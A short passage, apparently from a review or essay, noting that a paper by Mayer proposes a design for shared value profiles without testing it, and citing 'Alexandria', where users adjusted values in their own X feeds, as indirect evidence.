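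Nobody yet knows how serious these risks are, because the paper describes a design but reports no trial of it. Mayer leaves the standard format for profiles and the study of real communities to future work. *Alexandria* offers some indirect evidence, since people who could adjust dozens of values in their X feeds did so. But each person adjusted only their own feed and didn't have to agree on a profile with anyone else.
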